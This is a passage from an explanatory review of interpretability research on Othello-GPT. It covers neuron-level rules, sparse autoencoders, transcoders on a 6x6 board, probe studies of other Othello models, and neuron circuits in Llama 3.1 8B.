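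For each move, he worked out which rules applied, kept only the neurons assigned to those rules, and replaced all the others with their average activations. If the rules described the neurons well, the remaining neurons should still have flipped the right discs. They did in the L1N1411 example. Over many games, however, keeping these neurons worked no better than replacing every neuron with its average, except in later layers, where so many neurons matched a rule that much of the layer was still intact.

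Maar considered this mild evidence against the idea that individual neurons carry out interpretable rules. He noted that he had tested only a narrow set of rules, that his criterion for matching neurons could have been stricter and that his code might contain a bug, since he had checked only one example thoroughly. The rules he tested may also be more precise than the network's own. Each requires a complete line of discs with the right colours, whereas L1N421 checks only that two squares are filled, so a network built from rough rules like L1N421's could fail this test and still be a bag of heuristics.

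His test was also much more demanding than that of Singh and colleagues, who replaced neurons with trees but left every neuron without a good tree working. A set of neurons can be easy to describe and important to the model but still unable to perform the task without the other neurons.

Attention heads seem to play a large part in determining disc colours. Maar proposed that they copy each disc's colour from earlier moves, giving most weight to recent moves and to moves that flipped the disc. A simplified version of this mechanism matched the real attention layers on 81.8% of filled squares.

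Maar also got an unexpected result when he removed everything that layers 1 to 6 had written to the residual stream for the current move, except what layer 7's attention had already picked up. The model's top choice was then illegal 0.061% of the time, compared with 0.007% normally. The pattern neurons in layers 5 and 6 may still be essential, because layer 7's attention can use their output. But the model performs almost as well without their direct contribution to the move scores, which is what direct logit attribution measures.

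### Shortcuts late in the game

Pattern neurons can work only if the network has already computed the squares in their patterns. Yet from about move 30, the model often gets the legal moves right at an earlier layer than the full board. Nanda and colleagues found this in 2023 by comparing the first layer at which their probe read all 64 squares correctly with the first layer at which the unembedding ranked all the legal moves above the illegal ones. This happened more often as the game went on.

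A few wrong squares in an irrelevant corner could explain this, so they repeated the comparison with looser criteria. In one version, the probe had to get only 90% of the board right. In another, it had to get right only the squares that make each legal move legal, which are the ones a pattern neuron would respond to. The legal moves still often came first.

A blank square is more likely to be a legal move when the board is crowded, and a shortcut could exploit this. Nanda and colleagues suggested that the model might combine blankness with features such as whether a square is on the edge or surrounded by the current player's pieces. But the model still uses its internal board. When they edited that board after move 30, the predictions changed to match, with a low error rate. The model could therefore use shortcuts for a first guess and the board to refine it.

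The model also gives more probability to illegal moves as the game goes on. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, measured the total over 1,000 games and found that it rises to 7.1% at move 58. The model's top choice can still be legal nearly every time, because that depends only on which move scores highest. The rise could come from imprecise shortcuts or from errors in the model's representation of the board, since the probes' accuracy also falls late in the game. Lin and colleagues' F1 scores don't help separate these explanations, because they combine positions from all stages of the game.

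## Whether the finding holds with other methods and in other models

Most of what researchers know about Othello-GPT's neurons probably comes from a single training run. Li and colleagues released their model's weights, which Nanda studied. Lin and colleagues measured neurons against Nanda's own probe directions, which makes sense only on the same weights, because another run would store the board along different directions. Maar's *exploring how othellogpt computes its world model* also used an existing probe for flipped discs. Singh and colleagues describe Li and colleagues' model and build on Lin and colleagues' findings, so they probably used the same weights.

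These studies check one another's methods, but they can't show that a second network would develop similar neurons. Testing that would require training the same network from a different random start and counting its pattern neurons, which none of the work described here does. The closest evidence is L5N415, the three-square pattern detector in the 6×6 model. Such a neuron can evidently form in another network, but this is one example, interpreted from its weights without an activation histogram or an ablation.

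Several other researchers have trained their own Othello models, but they studied linear probes, or features found by other methods, rather than the MLP neurons.

### Model size

Lin and colleagues worried that Othello-GPT is far too large for its task, noting that a network of the same size can learn chess, which has a game tree nearly 10^100 times larger. A network with more neurons than it needs can have a separate detector for each board pattern. A smaller one might have to store patterns in superposition or find a more general method, and so might resemble a language model more closely.

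Othello-GPT has 16,384 MLP neurons, about 17 for each of the 960 board patterns that can occur in a game. A much smaller network can still have more neurons than patterns. In *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability*, He, Ge and colleagues (2024) trained a version with 1.2 million parameters, about a twentieth of the original number. It has 3,072 MLP neurons, about three per pattern, and its accuracy was 99.5%, compared with 99.9% for the original.

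A commenter under Lin and colleagues' post doubted that a general method would need less of the network's capacity. A network could use one check, such as "blank, theirs, mine in a straight line", for the whole board. But because a transformer has to test every square in the same pass, it would need a copy of the check for every place where the pattern might appear. Those copies may take up as much capacity as a separate rule for each square. If so, spare capacity doesn't explain why the network has neurons tied to particular squares.

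Nobody in the discussion tested either view. One participant suggested training a narrower network on fewer but more varied games to see whether a more compact method emerged.

### Features found by sparse autoencoders

If a network spreads a concept over several neurons, examining the neurons one at a time could miss it. A *sparse autoencoder* is a small second network that searches for such concepts without labels. It rewrites an activation vector x as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary:

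f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises the difference between x and x̂, plus a penalty that keeps most entries of f at zero. Each column of W_dec is one dictionary feature, and the matching entry of f is its activation.

He et al. trained dictionaries on the output of every attention and MLP layer in their small six-layer model. In layer 0 they found features for the latest move, some of which also indicated a disc it had flipped. Layers 1 to 4 had many features for the state of a square. In layer 5, the attention part had features for blank squares, and the MLP had features for legal moves, such as one that is active when B3 is legal and raises B3's score. Dictionary learning thus found every type of feature that earlier researchers had found with probes, but in a different network and without anyone specifying the features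 in advance.

These legal-move features are coarser than pattern neurons, since B3 may be legal along any line. But we would expect such features even if each neuron detects only a few patterns. The dictionary receives only the MLP's output, to which each neuron adds a · w_out. If five neurons detect different patterns but all raise B3's score, their outputs look nearly the same, and learning more than one feature for them would do little to improve the autoencoder's reconstruction. He and colleagues' results are therefore compatible with pattern neurons, and can't show whether the neuron or the dictionary feature is the better unit.

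The dictionaries also had defects. In the later MLP layers, the average number of active features was close to 128, the number of dimensions in the output, so the dictionaries hardly gave a sparse description. About 75% of the features in each dictionary were inactive. He and colleagues had trained the model without dropout to reduce redundancy, but still found many features with the same or nearly the same meaning contributing together. Dropout may therefore not be the only reason several of Othello-GPT's neurons support the same move.

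Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024), in a report that Cao and colleagues cite, had much less success. Their sparse autoencoders found only 9 of 180 board-state features in Othello-GPT (presumably three states for each of the 60 playable squares). Linear probes can read nearly the whole board from this network, so it does represent the features the autoencoders missed. An autoencoder's failure to find a feature is therefore weak evidence that the network doesn't represent it.

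The low number is also weak evidence against neurons as the right unit. The board state is in the residual stream, which has no neurons, so a direction is the natural unit there. Judging whether neurons are the right unit requires looking at what the MLP layers do with the board.

### Transcoders on a 6×6 board

A *transcoder* offers a closer alternative to neurons because it stands in for a whole MLP layer. It takes the layer's input and predicts the layer's output using a large dictionary of sparse features. Each feature, like a neuron, has an input direction, a threshold and an output direction.

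In *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Zhang (2026) trained a six-layer model on 6×6 Othello, then trained a transcoder with 8,192 features for each of the model's 512-neuron MLP layers. The model's legal-move accuracy was 99.62%, and it stayed above 99.2% when a transcoder replaced any one MLP layer.

Zhang then fitted a decision tree to each feature, with up to ten questions per prediction and about 700 possible questions about the board and the game so far:

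| Layer | Features tested | F1 above 0.99 | F1 above 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 258 | 58.1% | 84.9% |
| 1 | 444 | 16.7% | 75.7% |
| 2 | 647 | 10.4% | 67.5% |
| 3 | 896 | 4.9% | 48.7% |
| 4 | 542 | 4.1% | 57.6% |
| 5 | 2,938 | 1.8% | 70.8% |

Zhang concluded that early layers represent simple facts and later ones complex, distributed information. This seems to be the reverse of Othello-GPT, where most pattern neurons are in the second half of the network, but the two searches had different targets. A single question, such as whether anyone has played a certain square, is enough to describe many layer 0 features. A feature for a legal move is an OR over several lines, each an AND of several squares, and a tree with ten questions may be too small to describe it. Zhang's questions covered the number and spread of legal moves, but apparently not whether each square was legal, so a late feature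 could follow an exact rule and still get a low score. The decline is also much less steep at the looser threshold, although Zhang notes that most of the layer 5 trees are too complicated for people to understand.

The highest scores may overstate how well the trees do on ordinary games, if Zhang also scored them on balanced samples. Zhang trained the trees on samples with equal numbers of active and inactive cases, whereas the average layer 0 feature is active on only about 2.5% of moves. A tree that catches 99% of the active cases and wrongly flags 1% of the inactive ones would have an F1 score of 0.99 on a balanced sample. On ordinary games, where inactive cases are far more common, its precision would fall to 0.72 and its F1 to 0.83.

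Zhang argues that polysemantic neurons had limited Singh and colleagues' trees to an R² of about 0.8, and that sparse features remove this limit. The comparison can't support that argument because R² and F1 measure different things, Singh and colleagues used shallower trees on a different model, and Zhang didn't fit trees to the 6×6 model's own neurons. Lin and colleagues' 610 pattern neurons also had F1 scores above 0.99 without a dictionary. A dictionary doesn't guarantee one feature per concept either, since a layer 2 feature that detects a nearly full board had 29 duplicates.

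The transcoder features affect the model's predictions. Zhang swapped the activations of two layer 0 features, one for the move just played and one for a different move. The probability of the one square that would have been legal after the other move but not after the actual one rose from 0.05% to 14.1%. When Zhang switched off nine layer 4 features related to an opposing disc, the probability of a move that would be legal only without that disc rose from 0.02% to 7.37%. These experiments all used the same game, so it is unclear how often such edits work.

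### Probes and predictions in other Othello models

The evidence that other networks represent the board is stronger than the evidence about their neurons. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained networks with one to eight layers on random games. In the eight-layer network, linear probes for "mine" and "theirs" reached 99.5% accuracy, compared with about 75% for probes for "black" and "white". Nanda's finding about the board therefore also holds in a newly trained network. Even the smallest network, with one layer and one attention head, chose a legal move about 95% of the time.

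To test whether the networks use the board, Hazineh and colleagues edited the stream to match a different board and checked whether the predictions followed. The edits worked best in the middle layers of the eight-layer network. They also worked in a network with four layers and one attention head, but not in the one-layer networks. Hazineh and colleagues took this to mean that shallow networks encode the board without using it.

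Another possible reason is that the edit came after the one-layer network's only MLP had run, leaving no neuron to respond to it. The unembedding still follows, but a linear map can't compute the AND that makes a move legal. The test would then fail even if the neurons did detect board patterns.

According to Cao and colleagues, Vafa and colleagues found that the version trained on championship games sometimes predicts a move after one opening but not after another that leads to the same board. When they replaced even a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones, it produced mostly invalid games. The version trained on synthetic games did not have these problems.

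A network that relied only on pattern neurons and an accurate board would allow the same moves whenever the board was the same. The championship version must either represent the board differently depending on the order of moves or use other cues from the sequence. Cao and colleagues think it is probably memorising statistical regularities in its training games. Vafa and colleagues studied the network's predictions, so their results don't show whether it has pattern neurons. But the results suggest that the neurons in the synthetic version may be partly due to its training on random moves.

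### Neurons in language models

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) questions many researchers' assumption that a language model's neurons are too polysemantic to be useful units. It studies Llama 3.1 8B, an open model with about 459,000 MLP neurons. The main task was subject–verb agreement, such as preferring "are" to "is" after "The parents". Harder versions put other words between the subject and the verb.

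Arora and colleagues used 300 pairs of sentences to estimate how much each neuron contributed to the difference between the two verbs' logits. They kept the neurons with the highest scores, fixed all the others at their average activations, and tested the result on 40 new pairs:

faithfulness = (m_kept − m_none) / (m_full − m_none)

Here m is the average logit difference when only the chosen neurons, no neurons, or all neurons work normally. A score of 1 means the chosen neurons do as well as the full set. As a second test, Arora and colleagues held only the chosen neurons fixed, which should bring the score to 0 if the chosen set leaves out no important neurons.

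About 200 neurons gave nearly perfect results on both tests, and the paper's abstract says around 100 are enough to control the behaviour. These totals count a neuron twice if it matters at two different words. Circuits of sparse autoencoder features did no better than neuron circuits of the same size. Earlier comparisons had favoured autoencoders partly because the comparisons used the MLP layers' outputs, which mix the neurons' contributions together. Circuits built from the neurons' activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from those outputs, and a better method of estimating contributions closed the remaining gap with autoencoders.

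A small set of neurons can thus perform a task, but each neuron may also have unrelated roles in other texts. One of the agreement neurons, L30N13476, activates positively at the end of English phrases such as "Chen and Sandino" and negatively on plural forms in other languages. Another neuron, L21N10677, contributes to addition problems almost only when the answer ends in 1, but an automatic description based on ordinary text links it to the word "and" before lists. Anyone who looked only at addition would think this neuron was monosemantic. Othello-GPT allows a fairer test of monosemanticity because it was trained only on Othello games, so researchers can sample from the full range of its normal inputs.

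Single neurons can still have large effects. Arora and colleagues asked a model 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Changing one neuron's activation switched the model's top answer from the capital to the state in most cases. The full circuits are harder to interpret. For the Dallas question, their method found 257 important neurons, from which they picked 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions.

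The neurons also have many connections. Starting from the 1,000 most important neurons for subject–verb agreement, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 connections to reach a faithfulness of 80%. In 2025 work on weight-sparse transformers, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI made circuits simpler by forcing most of a model's weights to be zero during training, so that each neuron connects to only a few others. This requires a specially trained model, whereas Arora and colleagues' method works on existing ones.
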